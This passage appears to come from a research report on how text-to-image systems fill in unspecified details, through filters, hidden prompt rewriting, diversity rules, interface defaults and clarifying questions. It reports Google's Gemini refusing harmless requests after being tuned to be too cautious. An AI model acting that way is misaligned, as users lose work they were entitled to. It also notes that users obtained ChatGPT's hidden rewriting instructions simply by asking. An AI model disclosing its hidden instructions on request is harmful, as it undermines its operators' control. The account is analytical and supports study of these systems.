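If the system leaves 82 blank spaces, users can tell that something is missing. Riccio and colleagues saw such gaps on Bing, which returned fewer than the usual four pictures for "a liberal president", "a conservative president" and several similar prompts. If a system instead replaced each blocked image without notice, users would get a full set of 1,000 images, about 755 of them showing men. An auditor who saw only those images would blame the model for the entire imbalance, and might recommend retraining it when the filter was partly at fault.

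Auditors can also hide refusals by retrying blocked prompts. If a system blocks a prompt at random half the time, five attempts will produce at least one image 97% of the time. An auditor who records only whether the system eventually produced an image would find almost no refusals.

Missing images also complicate comparisons between systems. Dai and colleagues scored stereotyped defaults from 0 to 5, with higher scores meaning more stereotyping. Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16 and GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, but Nano Banana 2's average leaves out the fifth of requests that returned nothing, many of them about race and religion. Depending on what those images would have shown, its average over all requests could have been between 2.49 and 3.55. It would have scored higher than GPT Image 2 only if the missing images had averaged more than about 4.7, which is unlikely but possible. Dai and colleagues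 recommend comparing systems only on the prompts they answer, and publishing the refusal rate for each topic beside the score.

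## How systems rewrite prompts before drawing

Prompt revision adds to what a system would otherwise show, whereas a content filter can only take away from it. A language model receives the user's words, along with instructions that the user doesn't normally see, and writes a longer prompt for the image model. If someone types "a photo of a doctor" and the longer version describes a woman in her fifties in a village clinic, the text now specifies the doctor's sex, age and surroundings, which the image model would otherwise have had to fill in.

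This changes where a default comes from. Let r stand for one of the possible rewrites. If the image model sees only the rewrite, then

p(a | user's prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | user's prompt) × p(a | r)

The language model determines the first factor on the right, and the image model determines the second. If every rewrite states the doctor's sex and the image model draws it as stated, the images have the same mix of men and women as the rewrites. If no rewrite mentions sex, the image model's default mix mostly remains, though the other added words can shift it. For example, the image model may draw a different mix of men and women for a village clinic than for a research hospital.

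Language models add defaults of their own when they rewrite prompts. Google's developer documentation page *Use prompt rewriter* gives a sample request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. The system wrote a separate prompt for each of two images, and both prompts added a white shirt, a bow tie, a background of blue, green and yellow, and dramatic shadows. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, by Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, reports that Google's Imagen 4 turned the request "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, the man in a light blue linen shirt and the woman in a white sundress.

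### Why providers rewrite prompts

Systems rewrite prompts partly to make the pictures look better. The phrases that produce the best pictures differ from model to model, and finding them by hand is slow. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) automated the search in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*. They fine-tuned a language model on a small set of hand-crafted prompts, then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that produced more attractive images while keeping to the user's intention. On Stable Diffusion, people preferred the resulting images to those from hand-crafted prompts. Systems also lengthen prompts because models trained on long captions need long prompts to work well.

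Systems also rewrite prompts for safety. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from DALL-E 3 prompts and described branded objects in generic terms. Users obtained ChatGPT's hidden instructions by asking for them. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT could replace the name of an artist from the last 100 years with adjectives describing the artist's style, but could keep the names of older artists. The outlet considered the instructions genuine because different accounts received the same text.

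The same instructions told the model to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way", particularly for professions. Varying the people shown is a third purpose of rewriting, and it has caused most of the public argument about the practice.

Variety can also mean settings, colours or styles. *POET* (2025) describes a research tool that makes some images, works out what they have in common, and has a language model propose prompts that differ on those points. It scores each proposal by

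F(t) = Div(t) + λ × Sim(t, t₀)

where t₀ is the user's prompt and t is the proposal. Sim measures how close the two texts are, according to CLIP. Div is higher the less the new image resembles the pattern in the first ones. With a low λ, the images vary but may no longer show what the user asked for. With a high λ, the tool hands back something close to the original prompt. Commercial rewriters face the same trade-off, though their developers may handle it through the wording of the instructions.

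### What developers can see and switch off

Whether users can see the rewritten prompt depends on the provider and on how they access the model. When a developer uses OpenAI's Responses API, a language model automatically revises the prompt and the response includes the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", according to OpenAI. Google turned its rewriter on by default for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. Developers could switch it off, but Google warned that this might reduce image quality and the match to the prompt. Google returned the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.

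These tools are for programmers, and Urman and colleagues note that people using the ordinary web interfaces typically can't see the revised prompt or turn revision off. They also had to leave out xAI's image system because the field that held its revised prompts began coming back empty around March 2026.

### What rewriters add when a prompt names a place

To measure what rewriting contributes, Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts. It starts from 280 everyday prompts in English, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, including housing, holidays, policing and politics. Each prompt appears once with no place and once for each of 31 language-place pairings, which cover 15 languages. For Italy, the prompt is "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations.

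The researchers sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewrites and the images. They calculated two scores from the rewrites alone.

The first is the Contextual Markedness Score. Linguists call a category "marked" when speakers signal it explicitly, and "unmarked" when it goes without saying. For each prompt,

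CMS = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

Here e₀ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the rewrite when the prompt named no place, e_c is the corresponding list when the prompt named place c, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 0 if both rewrites mean the same thing. The researchers averaged the score over all the prompts for each pairing.

A prompt that names no place gets a rewrite most like the one for the United States, which had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, at up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa followed closely. Length accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in scores, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

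Language may explain some of it. The rewrites without a place all started from English prompts, while those for Finland started from Finnish or Swedish. GPT-Image also left about half of its rewrites in a language other than English, and the researchers machine-translated these before comparing them. But Germany's score was low, so using a language other than English doesn't by itself produce a high score.

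A high score isn't necessarily a fault either, since a living room in Finland ought to differ from one with no location. The Cultural Flattening Score asks whether the additions for a place keep repeating whatever the prompt is about. The researchers listed the words each rewriter had added and removed the names of places. They then scored every word by how often the rewriter added it for one place and how rarely for the others, a standard method called TF-IDF. From these scores they calculated

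CFS = (Prev + Spread) / 2

Prev (prevalence) is the share of the different words added for a place that are distinctive of it, meaning they score above the 75th percentile for that system. Spread is the share of prompts whose rewrites contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the different words added are distinctive and 90% of the prompts have rewrites containing at least one of the top ten, CFS is 0.55.

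Finland scored 0.55 in GPT-Image with Swedish prompts, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system in all three of its languages. In these contexts, only 15% to 22% of the vocabulary was distinctive, but 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The rewriters added "snow", "alpine" or "chalet" to almost every prompt about Switzerland. GPT-Image rewrote "a lawyer in Finland" as a lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings with a Finnish flag motif. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

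The score is an ordinary average of prevalence and spread, so a high spread can make up for a low prevalence, which is how Switzerland reaches the top. This is a weakness, because Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening. The spread figure is more informative on its own, since it is hard to think of a good reason for Alpine scenery in nearly every Swiss picture, from advertising to immigration.

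Some Arabic-speaking contexts were heavily marked but only moderately flattened, because the rewriters added many different words for them. The added words could still be stereotyped. For Egypt they included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and for Mexico "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". DALL-E 3 placed pyramids in the background for "a person doing sports in Egypt", and added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to an image of an Australian opposition politician.

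### Testing whether the rewriting causes the pictures

In the commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the words most distinctive of a place's images were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts for that place, depending on the system. This overlap doesn't establish which part of the system was responsible, because the image model might have added a detail such as a koala even without the rewrite.

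To test the causal effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues used two image models with no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. They gave each model the original prompt and then GPT-Image's rewrite of it, keeping all other settings the same. A vision model described every image, and the researchers compared the descriptions. The test covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, using only English prompts so that translation couldn't affect the results.

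The table shows how often certain words appeared in the descriptions of images from Flux-2-Dev. "Union" refers mostly to the Union Jack.

| Place in the prompt | Word in the description | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

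Since only the prompt changed, the rewriting must have caused these increases. SDXL showed a similar pattern, with "union" rising from 2.2% to 18.2% for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, because the image models already added clothing and food such as dhotis and curry without rewriting. The rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

The broader scores are harder to interpret. Markedness rose for all four places with Flux and for three of the four with SDXL. But the largest median increase in Flux, 0.084, was for the United States, whose rewrites differ least from rewrites with no place named, so part of the increase may come from the extra detail in any long prompt. Flattening also rose everywhere, most for the United Kingdom, by 34% in SDXL and 52% in Flux. Some of these scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so they aren't comparable with the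 scores for the commercial systems.

This test left out the places with the most repetitive rewrites, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment on one of them, Switzerland. They compared images from prompts translated into German, French or Italian, from English prompts ending "in Switzerland", and from GPT-Image's rewrites of those English prompts. Rewriting alone shifted the image descriptions by a median distance of 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in Flux, and introduced words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen". Translation and rewriting together shifted them slightly more, by 0.85 to 0.89 in SDXL and 0.71 to 0.75 in Flux. The researchers didn't check whether the models interpreted the translated prompts correctly, so some of the effect of language may be due to misinterpretation.

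Both causal tests used rewrites from one system, written by a small language model the researchers had chosen, GPT-5.4 nano. A larger model might write less repetitively, or might follow its instructions to add local colour more thoroughly. Software generated the image descriptions, and the researchers checked them informally on 150 images. The benchmark includes only one country in sub-Saharan Africa, Cameroon, and only one in Latin America, Mexico.

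Like DALL-E 3, the other two audited systems are being retired. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 to shut down on 1 December. The rankings of countries were fairly similar across three systems from two companies and more than a year apart, so newer rewriters probably show the same pattern, though nobody has yet shown this for the current ones.

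### The word "traditional"

A single added word can fill in much of what a prompt leaves out. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also known as Nano Banana Pro, for images of people from 206 countries and territories doing five ordinary things: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Each model made one image per country or territory for each activity, for a total of 2,060 images across both models.

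People wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the images. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65% for South Asia. In 15.9% of the jogging and football images, somebody wore clothes unsuited to the sport, a category that also included business suits.

OpenAI's API returned DALL-E 3's revised prompts, so Alsudais could count what the rewriter had added. The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the rewrites for cooking, 32% for coffee, 10% for jogging, 4% for football and 1% for working on a laptop. It appeared in 50.3% of the rewrites that produced images with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others.

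Roughly half of that gap could come from differences between activities, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the word puts people in traditional clothes. Rewrites of cooking prompts use the word partly because of the food. The rewrite for a Saudi couple, for example, mentions both "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and a traditional dish. Cooking images also show traditional dress more often than most, whatever the reason. If the word had no connection with clothing within any one activity, the mix of activities alone would still put it in the rewrites for about 39% of the images with traditional dress and 22% of the others, based on the clothing rates for the two models combined.

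Some rewrites are more clearly linked to traditional dress in the image. One for football asked for players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the image showed clothes that were both traditional and impractical. But the evidence can't show that rewriting accounts for the whole pattern. Traditional dress appeared in 25.7% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's images, not far below DALL-E 3's 31.1%, and Gemini's API didn't return revised prompts. Gemini's image model may have added the dress without a rewriter, or a hidden rewriter may have contributed. Alsudais collected the cooking and football rewrites in early 2025 and the rest late that year, so the rewriting instructions may have changed in between.

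The same study suggests why automatic testing wouldn't catch the problem. Three programs that score how well an image fits its prompt (CLIP, a copy of Google's ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini) all gave higher average scores to images with traditional dress when the prompt named a country. When the country was removed from the prompt, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the images without traditional dress. A developer who tuned a rewriter to raise such scores would reward it for adding the word "traditional".

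### Rewriting who appears

Providers have deliberately changed the people in their systems' images. Popular AI (2026), in *ChatGPT image bias*, traces the practice back to 18 July 2022, when OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 for requests that described a person without giving race or gender. The change was meant to make the images reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI called it "system-level", a term that doesn't specify the exact mechanism. That month, a user making storyboards complained on OpenAI's forum that a character's ethnicity changed between images.

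OpenAI openly used prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3 in October 2023. In an early trial, the people in the images had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe a wider range of people. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT expanded "a portrait of a veterinarian" into several scenes. On an internal test of how closely the system matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted, the old instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Passing the prompt through a second language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and the user's experience.

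The instructions could be very specific. Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described a set, extracted by Leben in December 2023, that required the model to specify people's gender and ancestry and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". According to Popular AI, the two found that the rule was gone a month later. Similar results continued to appear in the API. In January 2024, a developer asked for a girl called Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewrite gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities. A year later, DALL-E 3 rewrote the WORLDVIEW prompt "a family" as an East Asian mother and a Caucasian father with a Black, a South Asian and a Middle Eastern child. Such a family could exist through adoption, but the rewrite reads as if the system had assigned each person's ancestry without regard to the others.

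### The arithmetic of an added word

In the invented example, a guidance scale of 2 left the system with 94% male doctors. Suppose a rewriter now adds "female" to half of the requests, chosen at random. If q is the share of requests it changes, p is the share of men without the change, and e is the share of men who still appear when the prompt asks for a woman,

new share of men = (1 − q) × p + q × e

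With q = 0.5, p = 0.94 and e = 0, the share of male doctors falls to 47%, even though the image model and its settings are unchanged. Guidance, which had been increasing that share, now also works in the other direction, because it pushes half of the images towards the word "female".

The result depends on how often the model follows the rewritten prompt. In a test by Seshadri and colleagues, Stable Diffusion followed the gender in a caption 98% of the time, and at that rate the share of men would be 48%. In a test by Dai and colleagues, Qwen-Image produced the opposite of the stereotype only 54% of the time when prompted to do so where its defaults were strongest. If the altered prompts still produced men the other 46% of the time, the overall share of men would be 70%.

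Even when the image model follows the prompt, the rule makes the imbalance worse for nurses. If 5% of the system's nurses are men (another invented figure), adding "female" to half of the requests lowers that share to 2.5%. A rule that works for both jobs has to name a sex in every prompt, "male" in half and "female" in the other half. The leaked instruction on ancestry was a rule of this kind.

Suppose the prompt is "the founders of the Harwich Medical Society in 1805", an invented body with eight founders, all of them men. The prompt contains no word for sex, so a rule that looks for missing words treats it like "a doctor", even though the founders' sex is a historical fact. If the image model makes each founder a man 99% of the time, independently of the others, 92% of its group portraits show eight men. Adding "female" to half of the requests makes those portraits wrong. Assigning each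 founder a sex at random, with equal probability, leaves one correct portrait in 256.

An even split between men and women is a defensible reference distribution for doctors in general, but the only correct distribution for these founders is 100% men. Both prompts appear to leave gender open, so a system can distinguish them only if it knows about the society. Many language models know this kind of thing about well-known groups, but they need instructions to use that knowledge.

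### Gemini in February 2024

This failure led Google to pause the generation of images of people in Gemini, its AI assistant. According to Popular AI, Google gave two causes in its explanation on 23 February 2024. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for contexts where a range was inappropriate. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

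The first cause explains the mistake in the founders' portrait. The second resembles the overactive filters in other systems, and fixing one cause wouldn't have fixed the other. "Tuning" could mean retraining the model, changing its hidden instructions, or both, so the episode is better evidence about applying one demographic rule to every prompt than about prompt rewriting itself.

OpenAI later gave more weight to context. In its March 2025 account of image generation in GPT-4o, as summarised by Popular AI, the company acknowledged that the system's demographic choices may not match particular places or cultures, and committed to following explicit preferences. Complaints have continued about other systems. In September 2025, an Adobe Firefly user reported unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions.

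### For and against

One argument for rewriting prompts is that nobody deliberately set the share of men in pictures of doctors at 94%, so there is no special reason to think that leaving it alone respects the user's wishes. A provider can also change its rewriting instructions in an afternoon and withdraw them as quickly, while retraining an image model takes far longer. Where the API returns the revised text, outsiders can count words such as "female" or "snow" in thousands of rewrites without having to judge any pictures. And if stereotypes enter through the rewriter, as they did for Switzerland, work on the image model alone won't remove them.

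OpenAI listed the main objections to automatic rewriting in 2023. Rewriting can change what a prompt means, carry its own biases and go against what a user prefers. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Describing one person can also change how another is drawn. When a concert prompt described the guitarist as Asian but left the violinist's race open, the violinist tended to look Asian too. The word "African" had no such effect. To control a whole scene, a rewriter would have to describe everyone in it, which is how Kate's friends ended up with five ancestries among them.

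Systems may also revise prompts without the user's consent. A random change can even out who appears across a thousand users' images, but it is an error for the storyboard artist, who needed the same face in all ten frames. Providers could meet much of this objection by showing the revised prompt and letting users switch revision off, or by asking about important missing details. Neither approach helps someone who types five words and takes the first picture, because the provider still decides who appears in it.

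Rewriting is most harmful when the user already knows what the picture should look like. Popular AI, drawing on a Microsoft Research summary, describes an experiment in which 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target image. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting cut that advantage by 58%. The figure covers every kind of added detail, not only demographic details. A January 2026 version of the research reports that rewriting helps with some tasks and harms others, which fits the difference between a prompt like "a photo of a doctor" and a prompt for a picture that someone already has in mind.

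## How the interface chooses for the user

How much a system has to fill in depends on how much the user writes, which varies widely. In *DiffusionWorldViewer*, De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023) watched 18 people from 10 countries prompt Stable Diffusion. The less experienced users wrote short, generic prompts that often named only the subject. One asked for a "photo of a person in a pasture", expecting historical photos, and was surprised to get modern-day people. Beginners who typed "a family dinner" without specifying a photo or a painting sometimes got an image of the words "family dinner" with no people in it.

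Experienced participants wrote several sentences or even paragraphs, covering poses, actions and lighting. Two of them gave a picture they liked to software that describes images, then used wording from its description.

Long prompts leave things out too. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people to describe a photograph well enough for a system to recreate it. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, and their first prompts had a median length of 74 words. Follow-up questions still drew out details that made the result closer to the original.

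Much of the text in long prompts is also formulaic. In *Patterns of Creativity*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024) compared 1.8 million prompts from DiffusionDB, typed in October 2022, with an equal number from Civiverse, a collection from the image-sharing site CivitAI. Cinematic lighting, intricate detail and beauty were common topics in both. The researchers scored each prompt by how rare its words, word pairs and topics were. For example, "beautiful sunset" is a common pair, while "sunset underwater" is rare. Nearly 70% of the Civiverse prompts fell into the lowest of three groups for topic originality.

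They then compared 975 portraits whose prompts had the most original vocabulary with 975 whose prompts had the least. The first group's images were more spread out, with an average distance of 6.75 from the centre of their cluster, compared with 5.42 in the second. People who use unusual words may also want unusual pictures, so this doesn't prove that stock phrases make pictures alike. The vocabulary score also rises with the length of the prompt, so some prompts may count as unoriginal only because they are short. But a user who ends every prompt with "highly detailed, cinematic lighting" applies the same style to every subject, whatever the system's defaults are.

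### Settings the user never typed

Midjourney's *Parameter List* describes about 30 settings that users can add to a prompt. Users who add none still get a particular shape, resolution, model and style.

Midjourney makes square images unless the user asks for another shape. Google Cloud's *Configure aspect ratio* gives the same default for Google's image API, and suggests 16:9 for landscapes and 3:4 for advertisements and social media. The shape can influence what the picture contains. If the prompt asks for a doctor, a square suits a head-and-shoulders portrait, while a wide frame leaves space that the model has to fill, perhaps with a hospital ward.

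The preselected model can change without any action by the user. Crosley (2026), in *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, reports that Midjourney replaced V7 with V8.1 as its default on 10 June 2026, then switched to V8.2 on 24 July. A person who typed "a photo of a doctor" in May, late June and August could have used three different models. Users can avoid this by choosing a version in the settings panel, which Midjourney then applies to all their future prompts. Even then, a different model may make the picture. Crosley reports that when a user supplied a reference image of a person or object with a V8 request, Midjourney used V7 to render the picture.

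Some defaults have more to do with the provider's costs than with the picture. Midjourney said in *V8.1 Updates* that it was temporarily making standard resolution the default "to save compute during a server transition". Users could still switch to high resolution, which doubles the width of a square image from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels.

Midjourney also has a house style. Its "stylize" setting controls how strongly it applies its default aesthetic, according to an older version of its manual. A strong house style helps people who write short prompts, because a model can only make a striking picture from a few words by supplying the rest itself. When the company released version 5.1 in 2023, it called the model "more opinionated" and much easier to use with short prompts than version 5, as Willison (2023) reported in *Midjourney 5.1*.

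Exclusions also affect how a system fills in what a prompt leaves out. Midjourney's "no" setting lets users list things they don't want. Many diffusion systems use such a list, called a negative prompt, in place of the empty prompt in the guidance calculation, which pushes the image away from the listed items. An interface can also add its own list without showing it to the user. A hidden list such as "ugly, wrinkled, blurry", meant to prevent bad pictures, would probably also make images of old doctors rarer.

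### Saved preferences

Personalisation gives different users different defaults. Midjourney lets people create profiles that adapt its style to their taste. According to Prompt FAQs' *V8.1 Community Release Notes* (2026), users had to unlock such a profile before they could use V8.1. If personalisation affects who appears in images as well as their style, a researcher testing from a new account won't measure what long-standing users see.

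Midjourney asked people to rank images from V8.1 and said the ratings were helping it improve V8.2. The tastes of people who rank images may therefore influence other users' defaults too.

gen-ai.news' *Alpha Changelog* (2026) reports that Midjourney's test site now lets users save default parameters for a folder. This keeps a project consistent, but the defaults can stay in place after they have served their purpose, and a user who has forgotten them may mistake their effect for the model's own behaviour.

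Chat history can have a similar effect. Midjourney's *V8 Alpha* announcement describes a conversation mode, and general chat assistants may also keep notes about a user between conversations. If the language model that writes the image prompt can read this history, the system's default changes from p(a | prompt) to p(a | prompt, history). A user who mentioned that their aunt is a surgeon might get a picture of a woman when they later ask for a doctor. The picture is helpful if they had the aunt in mind, but puzzling if they had forgotten the remark.

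### What a user can notice in one, four or ten images

The number of images shown limits what a user can learn about a default. The OpenAI API returns one image by default, and the Gemini app returns at most ten. Apiframe's *Midjourney API*, a third-party guide, lists four images per request for V8.2.

In the invented example, 94% of the doctors are men before any prompt rewriting. A single image cannot show this spread. If the system makes n images independently, the chance that all of them show men is 0.94ⁿ. The table compares this with systems that show men 80% and 50% of the time.

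| Images shown | Only men, at 94% men | Only men, at 80% men | Only men, at 50% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 78% | 41% | 6% |
| 10 | 54% | 11% | 0.1% |

A grid of four men is fairly good evidence against an even split, since the 94% system produces such a grid about 12 times as often as an even system does. But it is only weak evidence for 94% over 80%. A user would need 49 images from the 94% system to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one woman.

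Real grids may be even less informative, because their images aren't always independent. EvoLink's *Parameter Overview*, a reseller's manual, explains that Midjourney's "chaos" setting is 0 by default, which makes the four images very similar. If the similarity extends to the sex of the people shown, more than 78% of grids would show only men, rising to 94% if all four images always showed the same sex.

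Small grids also make it hard to judge the effect of a change in wording. Suppose a user gets four men, changes the prompt to "a photo of a kind doctor" and sees a woman in the next grid. The word "kind" may not have caused the change, because 22% of the grids for the original prompt would also contain a woman. Repeating the old seed with the new wording would be a better test, but many users never see the seed.

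### Keeping the best of several

Choosing among several images narrows the result further. Eleven of the 18 people in the study by De Simone and colleagues described making many images and then keeping one. A product can also generate several images, score them with a reward model and show only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a system generates four candidates and shows the user the one with the highest score. An image from the lower-scoring half of its possible images is shown only if all four candidates come from that half, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). With ten candidates, the figure is 0.1%, so the user almost never sees an image from that half, whatever the score measures.

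The mix of men and women doesn't change if the score is unrelated to gender. Suppose instead that the product picks the higher-scoring of two candidates, and that a picture of a woman beats a picture of a man only 40% of the time (an invented rate). In 0.36% of cases both candidates show women, and in 11.28% one shows a woman and the other a man. Users therefore see a woman 0.36 + 0.4 × 11.28 = 4.9% of the time, down from 6%. A score that was higher for women would have the opposite effect, and one that was higher for attractive faces, as it is with several reward models, would make plain-looking doctors rarer.

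### Showing users the spread

DiffusionWorldViewer, a tool by De Simone and colleagues, generates five images for a prompt, classifies the people in them with FairFace, and shows the spread in bar charts covering two genders, seven racial groups and nine age groups. The user can then ask for an even split, the proportions in the United States census, a chosen set of groups, or a partial shift from the model's default towards an even split. For each image, the tool randomly draws a gender, race and age according to the chosen proportions and steers the denoising towards them.

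The charts and images led some participants to question results they might otherwise have accepted. One noticed that the prompt "a family dinner" had produced a family much like their own, then tested how the model showed other groups. A participant who had grown up in Kenya asked for a Maasai warrior in Nairobi and got a savanna in the background instead of a skyline. The charts didn't cover backgrounds, so the participant noticed this by looking at the images.

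Five images are too few for a reliable chart. Even a system equally likely to show a man or a woman would produce a split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in 37.5% of such charts, and the system with 94% men would show no women in 73% of them. Participants also noticed obvious mistakes in the racial labels. Most judged the images by eye instead, but one, who described themselves as face-blind, relied more on the charts and found them useful.

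Editing worked unevenly. One user, preparing a presentation about children in science, chose an even split to get more girls, but the tool also evened out ages and turned one child into an older woman. Several participants noticed that the people looked worse after editing. Others wanted to control attributes the tool didn't cover, such as body type, clothing, wealth and background, and one pointed out that such a list could go on forever.

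All the participants found it hard to choose a target. Five selected the census proportions, five picked the groups themselves, and four were undecided between the census and an even split. Many thought the controls could improve the representation of minorities, though one worried that people might use them to make demeaning images and another that brands might fake diversity in their advertising. The study had no comparison group, so it is evidence of how people reacted to the tool, but not that the tool improved their pictures.

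Commercial interfaces have begun to show users alternative styles. *Edit updates, thumbnail previews, and more* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a Midjourney test feature that displays thumbnails of the current prompt in the available styles. Users can compare styles before making a full image, but the thumbnails don't show how often the system makes other choices, such as depicting a doctor as a man when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

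### Asking before drawing

Another approach is to ask the user about missing details. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes assistants that use a language model to list what might be in the picture, with a probability and an importance for each item. For a breakfast on a wooden table, the list might give a 9% chance that the food is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork. Users can edit this list, which the researchers call a belief graph, or answer the assistant's questions.

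The probabilities are the language model's estimates of what the user wants. As Hahn and colleagues point out, they don't describe what the image model would draw from the original prompt. A belief graph could therefore give the doctor even odds of being a man or a woman while the image model drew men 94% of the time.

One of their three assistants chooses what to ask by calculating

score = importance × entropy, where entropy = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

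Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one value is certain and 1 when two values are equally likely. The table shows the formula applied to the doctor.

| Possible question (invented numbers) | Importance | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's sex, if the assistant expects 94% men | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Doctor's sex, if it expects an even split | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Colour of the coat, with four equally likely colours | 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

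With the first expectation, the assistant asks about the coat before the doctor's sex, even though it rates sex as far more important. So a strong stereotype in the language model can prevent the question that would correct it.

Hahn and colleagues tested the assistants over 15 rounds of questions with simulated users, who answered from a detailed description of a target image. They scored how well the final image matched the description, from 0 to 1. The best assistant raised the score from 0.37 to 0.66 on ImageInWords, a set of detailed captions, and from 0.35 to 0.96 on a set of design images. Gains on some measures levelled off after about ten questions.

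People also compared the images with the target. They ranked an assistant's image first between 78% and 97% of the time, depending on the image set and whether they judged content or style. An assistant's image would have come first 75% of the time by chance, because each ranking included three assistants' images and only one made without questions.

In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 60% said they were at least occasionally frustrated by a system's wrong assumptions. About 60% thought clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help, and another 31.5% thought they could. These respondents were judging a proposed feature, and they might find it less helpful in practice after answering many questions.

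### Gains and effort with real users

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, replaced most of the typing with choices between pictures. For instance, one question is what the main element of a hiking app's icon should be, and the user picks from pictures of a mountain, a boot and other options. The system chooses questions by a similar combination of importance and entropy.

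In one study, 128 people made a picture of their own design, half with a system that asked them questions and half by writing and revising prompts. Those who answered questions rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher on average. The researchers found no significant difference in workload, though the effort may still have differed. Participants considered 53% of the questions useful, and some wanted to be able to skip questions or go back.

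In a separate test with simulated users, automatically rewriting the prompt without asking the user anything helped little. On a set of professional design tasks, rewriting raised one measure of similarity to the target from 0.471 to 0.513. Questions chosen by a language model raised the score to 0.596, and questions chosen by the formula raised it to 0.613. Most of the improvement came from asking questions, and using the formula to choose them added little.

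Picture-based questions can introduce their own defaults. Wen and colleagues use the same seed for all the options and change only the feature being asked about, so that users can compare them fairly. But if the question is whether the doctor should be in a clinic or an operating theatre, both pictures may show the same kind of man, and the user might never think to ask for anyone else.

The questions may also shape what people want. One participant began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and, after six rounds of images, had a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals and lights under the furniture. Another said the process had brought out details they "had not thought of".

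M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask better questions. They hid some of the details in long descriptions of photographs and had the model question a simulated user. They rewarded the model according to the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. With a patient simulated user and one question allowed per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% for the untrained one. Both recovered about 14% without asking questions, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guessing.

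The 76 human participants used both versions and could stop answering whenever they liked.

| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the target image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model took people less time, but its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer. It also nearly doubled the gain in similarity, though both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1.

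When a user is trying to copy a photograph, every question the system asks about the image has a right answer. But someone who types "a photo of a doctor" may not have a particular doctor in mind. M R and colleagues define the value of a question as how much its answer is expected to improve the outcome for that user. If any doctor will do, asking about the doctor's sex takes time and has no value to the user, so a well-designed assistant would skip the question and use the default.

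Questions can therefore help individual users and still leave much of the overall skew in place. Suppose a third of users answer a question about the doctor's sex, half choosing a man and half a woman, and the rest skip the question and get the default of 94% men (again, invented figures). Men would still make up about 79% of the doctors the system draws.

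## What a neutral output could mean, and how audits test for it

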